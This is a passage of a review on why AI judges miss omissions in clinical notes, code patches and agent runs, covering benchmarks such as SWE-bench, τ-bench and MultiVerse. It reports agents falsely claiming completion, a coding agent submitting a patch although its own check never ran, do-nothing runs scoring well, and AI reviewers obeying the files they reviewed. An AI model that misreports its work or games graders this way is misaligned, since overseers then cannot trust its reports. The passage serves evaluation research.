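Fox and colleagues call a judge usable if its over-rejection rate is at most 10 percent and its catch rate exceeds its over-rejection rate by more than chance would explain. None of the five kinds of remedy they tried produced a usable judge.

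The three choices in the table, which were the first three remedies, together raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634, but they did not make the judge usable on single notes.

The fourth was rewording the judge's instructions. Composo's production judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Removing it lowered the catch rate from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions then raised it to 25.6 percent. Over-rejection was 12.1 percent with all three wordings, so the added instruction was a real improvement, though it fell just short of the researchers' limit.

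The fifth was GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model read the failures and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. The best rewrite of the judge's prompt beat the original by 7.3 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but by 0.4 points on 47 new consultations.

Fox and colleagues' explanation resembles the gap hypothesis. The judge can compare an invented symptom in the note with the transcript, but a missing symptom leaves no text in the note to examine. Repeating or improving the question "is anything missing?" doesn't change that.

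### Listing the facts and checking each

The remedy that partly worked was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appears in the note, instead of looking for omissions directly.

Fox and colleagues built this into a pipeline. One model call lists the facts without access to the note. A second removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the importance of the rest, which leaves about 38 facts. A checker classifies each fact as fully present, partly present or absent from the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions, with an over-rejection rate of 2.7 percent.

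The other version came from GEPA. An early run had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the facts and check each one, which the judge couldn't do because it had no room to reason. When the researchers let it reason and flagged every note scoring below 10 out of 10, it caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, with over-rejection of 6.2 percent. This version needs only one call, although these figures use the majority verdict of three runs. Fox and colleagues put the cost at about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. The single call gives only a score, however, and doesn't name the missing fact as the pipeline does.

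The rule for combining the verdicts also affects how many flawed notes are caught. One missing fact among 38 lowers the average by less than 0.03. In a smaller test where both rules wrongly rejected 2.1 percent of clean notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6 percent of the flawed notes, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6 percent. But flagging a note for one absent fact requires a carefully chosen list of facts. A cruder version that checked about 62 unfiltered facts flagged 98.7 percent of clean notes.

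Further tests on 131 omissions separated the effects of the list, the extra reasoning and the separate verdicts. The last row shows a simpler pipeline that doesn't grade the facts.

| What the judge does | D, omissions |
|---|---|
| Gives one score to the note | 0.57 |
| The same, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.63 |
| The same, with room to reason but no list | 0.67 |
| The same, with both | 0.70 |
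| Gives a separate verdict on each fact | 0.79 |

Some rows come from a single run, and the first row ranged from 0.51 to 0.60 across three runs, so the small differences are uncertain. The separate verdicts still had a clear advantage.

The same model, with the same causal mask, gave both the single scores and the separate verdicts, so the mask didn't prevent it from detecting that a fact was missing.

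A judge can also detect omissions without a restructured task. Fox and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro simply to score accuracy and completeness from 0 to 10. Flagging everything below 10 caught 44.9 percent of the omissions, with over-rejection of 9.6 percent, which is within their limit for a usable judge. They warn that this threshold may not work on other notes, but the single-call method depends on the same threshold. Gemini also reasoned a little before answering, because its developer doesn't let users turn reasoning off. The plain question's failure is therefore partly specific to one model with no room to reason.

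The pipeline may also have an unfair advantage because it works much like the process that built the test. Fox and colleagues respond that the crude version, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked pairs about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed. Without knowing which judge had given which answer, the physician sided with the pipeline every time. But the physician was an author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample.

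The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented content, because an invention doesn't remove any fact from the list. The average of its verdicts scored only 0.661 on added or altered statements, while the single call scored 0.978. The pipeline therefore has to run alongside a judge of accuracy.

### Facts restated elsewhere

Both methods fail to detect a deleted statement when the note restates the fact elsewhere. In 57 pairs, the team deleted the main statement but left a full restatement. For example, a note might no longer record an examination finding but still mention it in the doctor's conclusions. The pipeline caught none of the 57. The single call caught four, about the rate at which it wrongly flags clean notes.

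The checker searches the whole note, so it finds the fact and correctly reports it as present. The prompt for the simpler pipeline even includes an instruction to accept a fact in an unexpected section. Whether this is a failure depends on the note's purpose. The note is adequate if the fact only has to appear somewhere in it, but Fox and colleagues argue that a reader may look only under the expected heading. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving statement was under a different heading. They suggest checking each section separately but haven't tried it.

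### Notes from real scribes

The team also ran three judges on notes from commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and had found no errors in another 174. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Caught, test notes | Over-rejection, test notes | Caught, real notes | Over-rejection, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3 | 6.5 | 29.9 | 9.8 |
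| Pipeline | 24.6 | 2.7 | 51.7 | 22.4 |
| Single call | 36.9 | 6.2 | 85.1 | 44.2 |

The thresholds didn't work as well on the real notes. Real notes leave out many things, and some of the apparent over-rejection may be correct rejections of notes with omissions that the panel missed. After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, the single call caught 32.2 percent with over-rejection of 5.2 percent. A hospital using this method would need its own set of clean notes to choose a threshold.

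The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it identified a fact that matched the panel's finding. The count of 34 is approximate because the team matched facts by shared words.

### Other judges and human readers

Several other studies from 2026, cited by Fox and colleagues, also found that judges are worse at noticing omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models reviewing a flawed answer key caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Dahlberg and colleagues found that a clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications, in three languages. DeLucia and colleagues found that judges did little better than chance at assessing the completeness of chatbots' medical answers, and that better prompts mostly changed how often the judges flagged a problem.

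Hussain and colleagues found the opposite in replies from mental-health chatbots, where omissions were easier to detect than invented content. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the different task and to the use of F1, which depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a judge flags 60 percent of flawed replies and 20 percent of sound ones. Its F1 is 0.67 if half the replies are flawed but only 0.35 if a tenth are. A judge could therefore have a higher F1 on omissions just because they were more common. Fox and colleagues don't say how common each fault was, so the F1 explanation is unconfirmed.

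Human readers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues didn't test any, but they cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the planted errors. In other studies, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4 percent of omissions, and radiologists found 42 to 92 percent of missing words in reports.

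These figures are hard to compare with the judges' results because the tasks differ and the physicians in the first experiment had no source document. Fox and colleagues also don't report over-rejection rates for any of the readers, which matters because a reader who flagged everything would catch every omission. Fox and colleagues found no figures for facts restated elsewhere in a document, so people may miss those too.

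## Code review: patches that leave required work out

A judge of code usually has much less to go on than a judge of clinical notes, which can compare the note with a transcript of the consultation. The code judge gets an issue, which is a short bug report or request, and a patch, which is the change a programmer or coding agent proposes in response. The patch normally arrives as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed with a few unchanged lines around them.

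A diff doesn't show changes that a patch should have made but didn't. If a fix needs changes to three functions and the patch changes only two, the third function doesn't appear. In AbsenceBench, models did worst on pull requests, but they had the full original to compare with the shortened copy. In code review, the judge has to work out from the issue what a complete patch would contain.

### A guard that lets the integer 1 through

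Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe a patch for Django, a Python framework for building websites. A Django query can select records by whether a field is empty, using an option called `isnull` that should be either True or False. The issue asked Django to reject any other value. A coding agent running GPT-5.4 added this guard, in which `self.rhs` is the value the user supplied:

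`if self.rhs not in (True, False): raise ValueError(...)`

The guard is in the right place, looks correct and stops a value such as "yes", but it lets the integer 1 through. Python treats 1 as equal to True, and `in` tests for equality, so `1 in (True, False)` is true. The official test for this issue, which the agent never saw, fails.

The agent had also written a test that supplied the integer 1 and expected an error. That test would have exposed the fault, but the testing tool found no tests to run, and the agent submitted the patch anyway. Someone skimming the diff would see a sensible guard and a matching test.

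### What judges catch from the diff alone

The Django patch is one of 154 GPT-5.4 attempts, collected by Guo and colleagues, to fix issues in ten Python projects. The issues come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Each issue has one set of hidden tests that fails on the old code and must pass after the fix, and a second set that already passes and must keep passing.

Only 53 of the 154 patches passed both sets. The researchers classed 76 of the 101 defective ones as omissions, 16 as submissions with no code changes, and 9 as regressions, which break something that used to work.

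The figure of 76 is probably too high. The three classes account for all 101 defects, so there is no class for a patch that attempts the right change and gets it wrong. The Django guard counts as an omission, although one could equally call it a faulty condition. The tests may also reject valid solutions because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out.

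The judges answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided. The researchers first tested the judges on a design set of 32 attempts, which they used to settle details of the method. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, saw only the issue and the diff and accepted all nine omissions. GPT-4.1 caught 27 percent of defects, which is consistent with three of the set's 11. The judges rarely rejected a correct patch, but only because they accepted almost everything. Reading the full record of the agent's work didn't solve the problem. One 32-billion-parameter judge that read it caught 17 percent of omissions.

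All of these patches were final submissions, and the judges had to decide whether to accept them, so a missing end marker can't explain the misses.

### Naming the missing piece

Guo and colleagues took correct patches and deleted one piece from each, to control what was missing. In the 15 hardest cases, they removed a branch of the logic, so the code still ran. The judges received organised notes about each patch, first without an item naming the missing piece and then with one.

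| Judge | Catch rate, notes only | Catch rate, missing piece named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 1.00 |

An empty section in the same format didn't produce the gain, so the item's content mattered. But all 15 patches lacked the named piece, so a judge that believed every note would also score 1.00. Finding the missing piece is the hard part, and judges caught only 27 percent of omissions of this type when software produced the notes.

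Coding agents have the same difficulty when they write patches. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a formal specification for each of 500 issues. Each specification stated precisely what the new code must do, in a form that a program can check. Claude solved 95.1 percent of the issues with a correct specification and 85.0 percent without one. When Claude had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

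A panel of models then audited specifications that Claude had written. On average, 42.5 percent covered too little of the behaviour that the issue required, but only 3.9 percent described the functions they did cover so loosely that a faulty version could pass.

### Unchecked notes and official test results

Guo and colleagues next compared two kinds of evidence on the other 122 attempts, 90 of which were defective. The first kind, unchecked notes, organised the changed code, the issue's requirements and possible problems, but nobody had tested whether those problems were real. The second kind, official evidence, added the results of the hidden tests.

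| Judge | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

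With unchecked notes, every judge rejected good and bad patches at nearly the same rate, with a difference of at most ten percentage points. Two judges rejected slightly more of the good patches. A program that rejected 70 percent of patches at random would do about as well as Llama. The notes made judges reject more patches than they did from the diff alone, but the extra rejections included good patches as well as bad ones.

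The Django patch helps explain this. Its notes included a correct warning that the guard might mishandle 0 and 1, and Llama rejected the patch. But they also included a warning that the patch edited test files, which many correct patches do.

Giving the judges official test results removed the trade-off for five of the six. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper bound, because nobody has official tests for a new issue. The same results also determined which patches counted as defective, so this setup mostly tests whether a judge can read and act on an answer already in its prompt.

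Even so, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected almost half of the acceptable patches. In a follow-up, the researchers examined 198 of these wrongful rejections, and 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. In one, the judge wrote that the official tests had failed but quoted the lines showing they had passed. Telling it to treat the official results as decisive didn't fix this. The researchers recommend letting a program act on a clear test result instead of having a model interpret it.

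### Submissions with no code changes

The simplest such rule concerns empty patches. Guo and colleagues collected another 198 attempts, from GPT-5.4 in nine other programming languages and from Claude Sonnet 5 in Python. Sixty-one were correct patches and 137 contained no code changes. In one attempt, Claude used all 12 of its allowed turns reading and searching and never edited a file. The turn limit may explain many of the other empty patches.

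Judging from the diff alone, Llama accepted 64 of the 137 empty submissions, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 126. An empty patch leaves the program unchanged, so the tests that failed before will still fail. A mechanical rule that rejects any empty diff therefore gets all 137 right, but it catches nothing else and would miss a patch that only added a comment.

The two sets of hidden tests correspond to the prohibitions and requirements of the formal argument. The tests that must keep passing are prohibitions against breaking what already works, and an empty patch passes all of them. Only the tests that must start passing can reveal that required work is missing. Llama once accepted an empty submission by three votes to two, even though it had the official test results. In the accepting votes, it cited only the tests that had kept passing.

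A project without tests for the new behaviour can check only that a patch does nothing prohibited. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compares model-written and human-written code for 212 changes to open-source projects. The failures it lists include patches that changed nothing, and it warns that a failed fix can go unnoticed when the project has no relevant tests.

### Checking patches without official tests

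For new issues, Guo and colleagues built a cascade, a series of checks that stops at the first one to reach a verdict:

1. If the patch contains no code changes, reject it.
2. If a static check, which analyses code without running it, finds an error that the patch caused, reject it.
3. Have a model write a test from the issue and the patch, and keep the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code. Accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
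4. If there is still no verdict, have Llama-3.1-8B vote five times, with "uncertain" as an option.

On 121 attempts that the researchers hadn't used for design, the cascade caught 76 percent of defects but rejected 66 percent of acceptable patches. On 59 attempts by another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught 80 percent of defects and rejected 67 percent of acceptable patches.

The cascade reached a verdict on 89 percent of the 121 patches, and a third of those verdicts were wrong. Rejecting every patch would have been wrong only 26 percent of the time, because most patches were defective. The reported rates imply that the cascade accepted 19 patches, 15 of them defective.

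The first three steps settled only 36 cases. Llama voted on the other 85 in the final step and produced 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections.

Rejecting a patch because a generated test failed was right 82 percent of the time, while accepting one because a generated test passed was right 30 percent of the time. A patch must do everything the issue requires, so a single missing behaviour is enough to reject it, but accepting it requires checking every required behaviour.

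Suppose an issue requires five behaviours, every defective patch lacks exactly one, and the test checks one of the five at random. Correct patches always pass, and defective patches pass four times in five. If 70 percent of patches are defective, then

Pr(acceptable | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35.

A failing test proves that the patch is defective, but a passing test only raises the chance that the patch is acceptable from 30 to 35 percent.

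The real tests were less reliable than that. About 30 percent of the held-out patches with any code changes were acceptable, so a pass gave the cascade almost no information. In one Django case, the generated test checked only part of the required behaviour, and the cascade accepted a patch that fails the official tests. A failure didn't prove a patch wrong either, because some tests required more than the issue did. Both the agent's patch and the developers' correct patch failed one such test.

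### Correct code that judges reject

Other researchers have found that judges reject a lot of correct code, which seems to conflict with Llama's acceptance of all nine omissions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 short programming tasks. Without running the code, the models had to decide from the task description whether it met the requirement. The table shows the results in percent for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

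| Judge | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 74.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 | 35.1 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.5 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 91.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

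Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter and Mistral more lenient, but had little effect on Gemini and Claude. When the prompt also asked for a corrected version, GPT-4o rejected 87.9 percent of the correct solutions.

In many of these rejections, the judge reported omissions that didn't exist. In almost half of the explanations, it claimed that the logic was wrong or that steps were missing, often without giving an example that would fail. In another 14 percent, it relied on a requirement it had invented.

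Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In one, it accepted every omission when given only a diff, which contained a few changed lines from a large project. In the other, it rejected three quarters of the correct exercises, each a complete short function with a clear description. The prompts also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

The results with unchecked notes are better evidence that the two errors can coexist, because the judge, prompt and patches stayed the same. Llama failed to reject 30 percent of the defective patches and rejected 75 percent of the acceptable ones. How often a judge rejects patches is separate from how well it tells good ones from bad. Warnings and requests for explanations can make a judge reject more often, but a judge that can't check whether something is missing will still make both errors.

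A judge's rejections can be checked by running the code. When a rejection came with a proposed fix, Jin and Chen ran the original and the fix on the same tests. They reversed the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. Llama's wrongful rejection rate on MBPP fell from 90.8 to 23.6 percent, while its acceptance of faulty code barely changed. However, the method used the benchmark's own tests along with generated ones, so it had much the same advantage as the judges that saw official results.

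*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers and found that benchmarks for automated code review make limited use of running the code.

### Incomplete patches that pass the official tests

Even official tests don't cover everything a patch should do. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the code a patch affects from tests that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

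To measure how many passing patches are wrong, Ma and colleagues had a model search for inputs on which Claude's passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Claude's patches passed the tests on 85.0 percent of issues, but that share fell to 58.2 percent after excluding patches for which the search found a difference. Nearly a third of the passing patches therefore behaved differently from the developers' fixes on at least one input.

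A patch that behaves differently from the developers' version may still be correct, and the difference often has a cause other than an omission. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 77 such patches that had passed the tests. In four, the difference came from a necessary change the agent had left out, and in 21 it came from something the agent had added. The researchers judged 22 patches clearly wrong, including six partial fixes and 11 that broke something else. They couldn't judge another 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in enough detail.

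This can be reconciled with Guo and colleagues, who classed three quarters of defects as omissions, because Wang and colleagues looked only at patches that had passed the tests. A patch that lacks the main behaviour usually fails the tests, so omissions can be the most common defect overall and still be rare among patches that pass.

Official tests also can't detect missing work that doesn't affect how the program runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), none of the 15 patches its staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four had passed the developers' tests, but none of the four included adequate new tests, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four. Four patches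 are a tiny sample, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

In a later study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four of the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, to review 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68 percent of the human-written patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the model-written patches that pass the tests.

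These refusals don't show that half of the passing patches are incomplete, because maintainers also refused patches for poor style and damage to other code, not only for failing to solve the issue. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, so its study doesn't count one of the most common omissions in the earlier study. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback.

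### Reviews of instruction files

Many software projects now include instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents which commands to run and which rules to follow. These files have no tests. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. They classified the reviewers' comments by the concern they raised, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

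The most common concern was that the file was incomplete, meaning it lacked a rule, command, prerequisite or example that an agent would need. This concern made up 24.6 percent of human comments and 5.4 percent of AI comments. The gap is partly because many AI comments only summarised the change. Among comments that raised any concern, incompleteness still accounted for about a third of the human ones and a tenth of the AI ones.

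These figures show what AI reviewers commented on, which may differ from what they can find. To test directly what they can find, Yang and colleagues gave three AI review tools the full project and checked how many of 1,912 validated human concerns each one raised. The last two columns are percentages.

| Tool and model | Missing-content concerns raised, of 648 | Share of missing-content concerns | Share of all concerns |
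|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 27 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The tools missed nearly everything, and they did about as badly on missing content as on other concerns, so this test doesn't show that they are especially bad at catching omissions. The test may also understate what the tools can do. An instruction file could always include more, so a tool might point out a real gap and get no credit because no human had mentioned it. About a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals that didn't address the instructions.

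The tools may also have had trouble with these files in particular because an agent normally loads a project's instruction file as its own instructions. In several cases, the AI reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess.

AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code than on instruction files. Yang and colleagues cite one code benchmark in which individual tools found 20 to 32 percent of the expected concerns, and another in which the best tool scored 73 to 77 percent. They attribute the gap between code and instruction files to the lack of an outside standard for instruction files. A reviewer can check whether a command runs, but often only someone who knows the project can tell that a rule is missing.

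## Grading agents: runs that stop early or do nothing

An agent's task often ends with an action instead of a document. When a customer-service agent cancels a booking or pays a refund, success depends on whether the company's database changed correctly. The record of the run, called a trajectory, lists, in order, the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to other software, such as a booking system) and their results.

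A judge can grade a run at three levels:

- each action, using the trajectory up to that point
- the whole trajectory, once the run has ended
- the final state of the environment, such as the database, however the agent reached it

Suppose a customer is owed a refund, and the agent says it has paid without ever calling the refund tool. Comparing the final database with the correct one reveals the missing payment. A judge that reads the whole trajectory can notice that the call never happened, but only if it looks for the call instead of trusting the closing message. The omission is hardest to catch for a judge that grades single actions, because the agent could still make the call at any point before its last message. Comparing databases can't show whether the agent asked the customer to confirm before acting.

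### An agent that returns at once

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test in which agents help simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program computes the reward

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the text the task requires, such as the amount a customer would save.

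Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited this and nine other benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35 percent of the airline tasks, so in principle it could have earned its whole airline score from tasks that required no action.

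One of the airline tasks shows how this happens. A customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The correct final database is therefore the original one, and the task has no required text. For the agent that does nothing:

- The database hasn't changed, so r_action = 1.
- The list of required texts is empty, so none is missing and r_output = 1.
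- The reward is 1 × 1 = 1, the same as for a correct refusal.

The program grades only after the conversation has ended, so an end marker would not help. The fault is in the criterion "leave the database as it was", which only prohibits changes, so an empty run always satisfies it. The task did not also require the agent to tell the customer why there would be no refund. Requiring the word "refund" isn't enough, because a message that promises a refund also contains it. According to the audit's checklist, text matching has to handle negation.

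Measuring reliability makes the problem worse. Yao and colleagues also report the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, this chance falls from about 61 percent for one attempt to about 25 percent for eight. The agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its score on the airline tasks stays at 38 percent for any k.

A model judge can have the same fault. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepts an empty reply whenever the correct answer is "N/A".

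### Closing the loophole

Some later work on τ-bench addressed a different problem, errors by the simulated customer. The paper on its successor, τ²-bench, reports such errors in 40 to 47 percent of conversations with the original simulator. The rate was 16 percent in a new telecom domain, which restricts what the customer can do.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could pass by doing nothing. The benchmark simulates 35 services, including Gmail and Slack, and gives agents tasks that span several of them. An agent that called no tools and sent one fixed, uninformative reply passed 0 of 397 tasks. Yang and colleagues also checked five similar benchmarks and found that none reported a baseline of this kind, although all five have final states complex enough to rule out trivial success.

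MultiVerse uses up to four checks per task, and an attempt has to pass all that apply:

- A program tests the final state for required properties.
- A model judge compares the agent's changes to the database with those of a reference solution.
- A second judge compares the closing message with a reference answer, including when the task requires no change to the database.
- A third judge checks whether the agent followed special instructions, and it is the only one that reads the trajectory.

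The check on the closing message would fail a silent agent in the refund task, because silence doesn't match a reference answer that explains the refusal. But it also reintroduces a model judge, which can make mistakes. Human reviewers audited a sample of verdicts on attempts by ten models. The judge of closing messages had passed 6 of the 38 cases that the reviewers considered failures, while the database judge had passed 5 of 86 and the instruction judge none of 47. Some of the wrong passes happened because the judge had no record of the run to check the agent's claims against. Another check usually caught the failure anyway, so correcting every judge error would have lowered the success rate only from 44 to 42 percent.

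The benchmark also shows how often agents skip a required step. In one group of tasks, the agent needs a fact that only the user knows, such as a new time for a family dinner. In 29.5 percent of attempts at these tasks, the agent finished after a single turn without hearing from the user. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 of these attempts, and in 99 the agent had made no real request to the user. GPT-6 Astra heard back from the user in 96.2 percent of its attempts, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only 47.7 percent.

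Attempts without a reply succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent for the others. Those 248 successes, out of 18,000 attempts overall, usually came from a default choice that happened to be right or from a clue in the user's files. A grader that checks only the final state can't distinguish a lucky guess from a choice based on an answer the agent asked for. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in τ-bench, where an agent can pass after processing a customer's return without getting the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

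### False claims of completion

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that report success when the database shows failure. It covers 9,876 τ²-bench runs, 1,730 of them failures, by eight models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". A manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

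| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In some of these runs, the agent did some work. An agent that made one of two requested changes and truthfully reported that one would probably count as claiming success, because the search matches completion phrases and the database is still wrong.

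In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also act and check whether the problem is gone, which may explain the low rate there. Advani treats this as only a promising lead, because the domains also differ in other ways.

Five model judges then read a sample of the runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges had the whole record of each finished run, including the fact that it had ended.

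Advani attributes the failure to confident language. Runs in which the agent said it had finished received noticeably higher completion scores, whether or not it had succeeded. But two of the prompts left out the agent's closing message or everything it had written, and the judges still stayed at or below 0.65. Misleading language therefore can't be the only cause, and the judges must also have had trouble working out from the tool results whether the job was done.

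A second test, on a benchmark of phone-style apps called AppWorld, is weaker evidence than the best judge's score of 0.54 suggests. The test compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure. The judge was asked whether the agent had completed its task, which it hadn't in either kind of run. A perfect judge would therefore answer "no" to both and score about 0.5.

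A much simpler program, which counts words and word pairs in the trajectory, did better than the judges on τ²-bench. It reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't trained on. The comparison favours it because it had learned from labelled examples of false success, which the judges didn't have. Advani recommends using such programs to choose which runs a person should review, and training them separately for each domain.

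A closing report can also mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of sales files, and one of the files won't open. The agent correctly reports the totals for the files it read but doesn't mention the one it couldn't open. Checking each sentence of the report wouldn't reveal the omission. A judge would have to find the failed file in the trajectory first and then look for it in the report, much as Fox and colleagues' pipeline lists the facts of a consultation before reading the note.

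### Judges that look for themselves

Judges of agent records sometimes do better than this. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. For each of five benchmarks, the researchers chose the judge that had done best on the other four, and it was right in 85.7 to 92.1 percent of runs. These judges had screenshots, which can show the result of an action directly. They also judged an ordinary mix of runs, whereas the only failures in Advani's comparison were those where the agent claimed success.

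The phone judges also made the opposite mistake, rejecting completed work. Some relied too much on the last screenshot and missed evidence from earlier steps. In other cases the change wasn't visible, such as a setting switched internally or a deletion with no visual confirmation. A judge that rejects everything it can't confirm will therefore reject some finished work.

A judge with access to the environment has less to guess. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read the trajectory with judges that could also use tools. For tasks involving files, databases and office software, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could inspect. For search tasks, the judge could look things up. Across 516 trajectories, access to tools raised the average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72.

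The improvement covers failures of every kind, so it doesn't show how many early-stopped runs each type of judge wrongly passed. Because successful runs are normally shorter, the researchers included long successes and short failures in the office tasks so that a judge couldn't use length as a clue. Access also wouldn't have helped with the refund task, where the database was as it should have been.

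### Grading one step at a time

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), the judges received each step of a run along with the earlier record, but nothing later. The same restriction applies to process reward models. The list of possible errors included omissions, such as a question the agent should have asked or a tool call it should have made.

Under the prompt, the judge should assume that any action the agent announces will happen in the next step, unless the current step ends the run. The rule is sensible for a run in progress, and the exception is right, but the example prompt has no field marking the last step. The judge therefore has to recognise the end of the run from the step's content. If it doesn't, an agent can announce a refund, stop without issuing it and avoid an objection.

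Human annotators reviewed 1,131 steps that the judges had flagged in customer-service and data-science runs. They agreed with both the location and the explanation in 555 cases, and with the location alone in another 289. The other 287 steps should not have been flagged. In one example, a judge objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step, an error that the rule about announced work is meant to prevent.

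The annotators looked only at flagged steps, so the data don't show how many omissions the judges missed. Counting errors of all kinds, the strictest judge correctly located 48 faulty steps in 40 data-science runs and another located 34 in the same runs, so the second missed at least 14. Pisupati and colleagues point out that earlier collections, including AgentRewardBench, compare only the judges' final verdicts with human ones and don't assess the explanations.

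### Predicting the outcome from a partial run

Whether an unfinished run reveals its outcome depends a good deal on the task. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a small network called Precog-RM to represent a run as a point, based on the agent's actions and the results they produced. For each task, the method first averages the points of a few successful runs and, separately, of a few failed ones. A new run then gets the probability

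p = e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b)),

where a is its distance from the average success and b its distance from the average failure. A run at distance 1.0 from success and 3.2 from failure gets a probability of 0.90.

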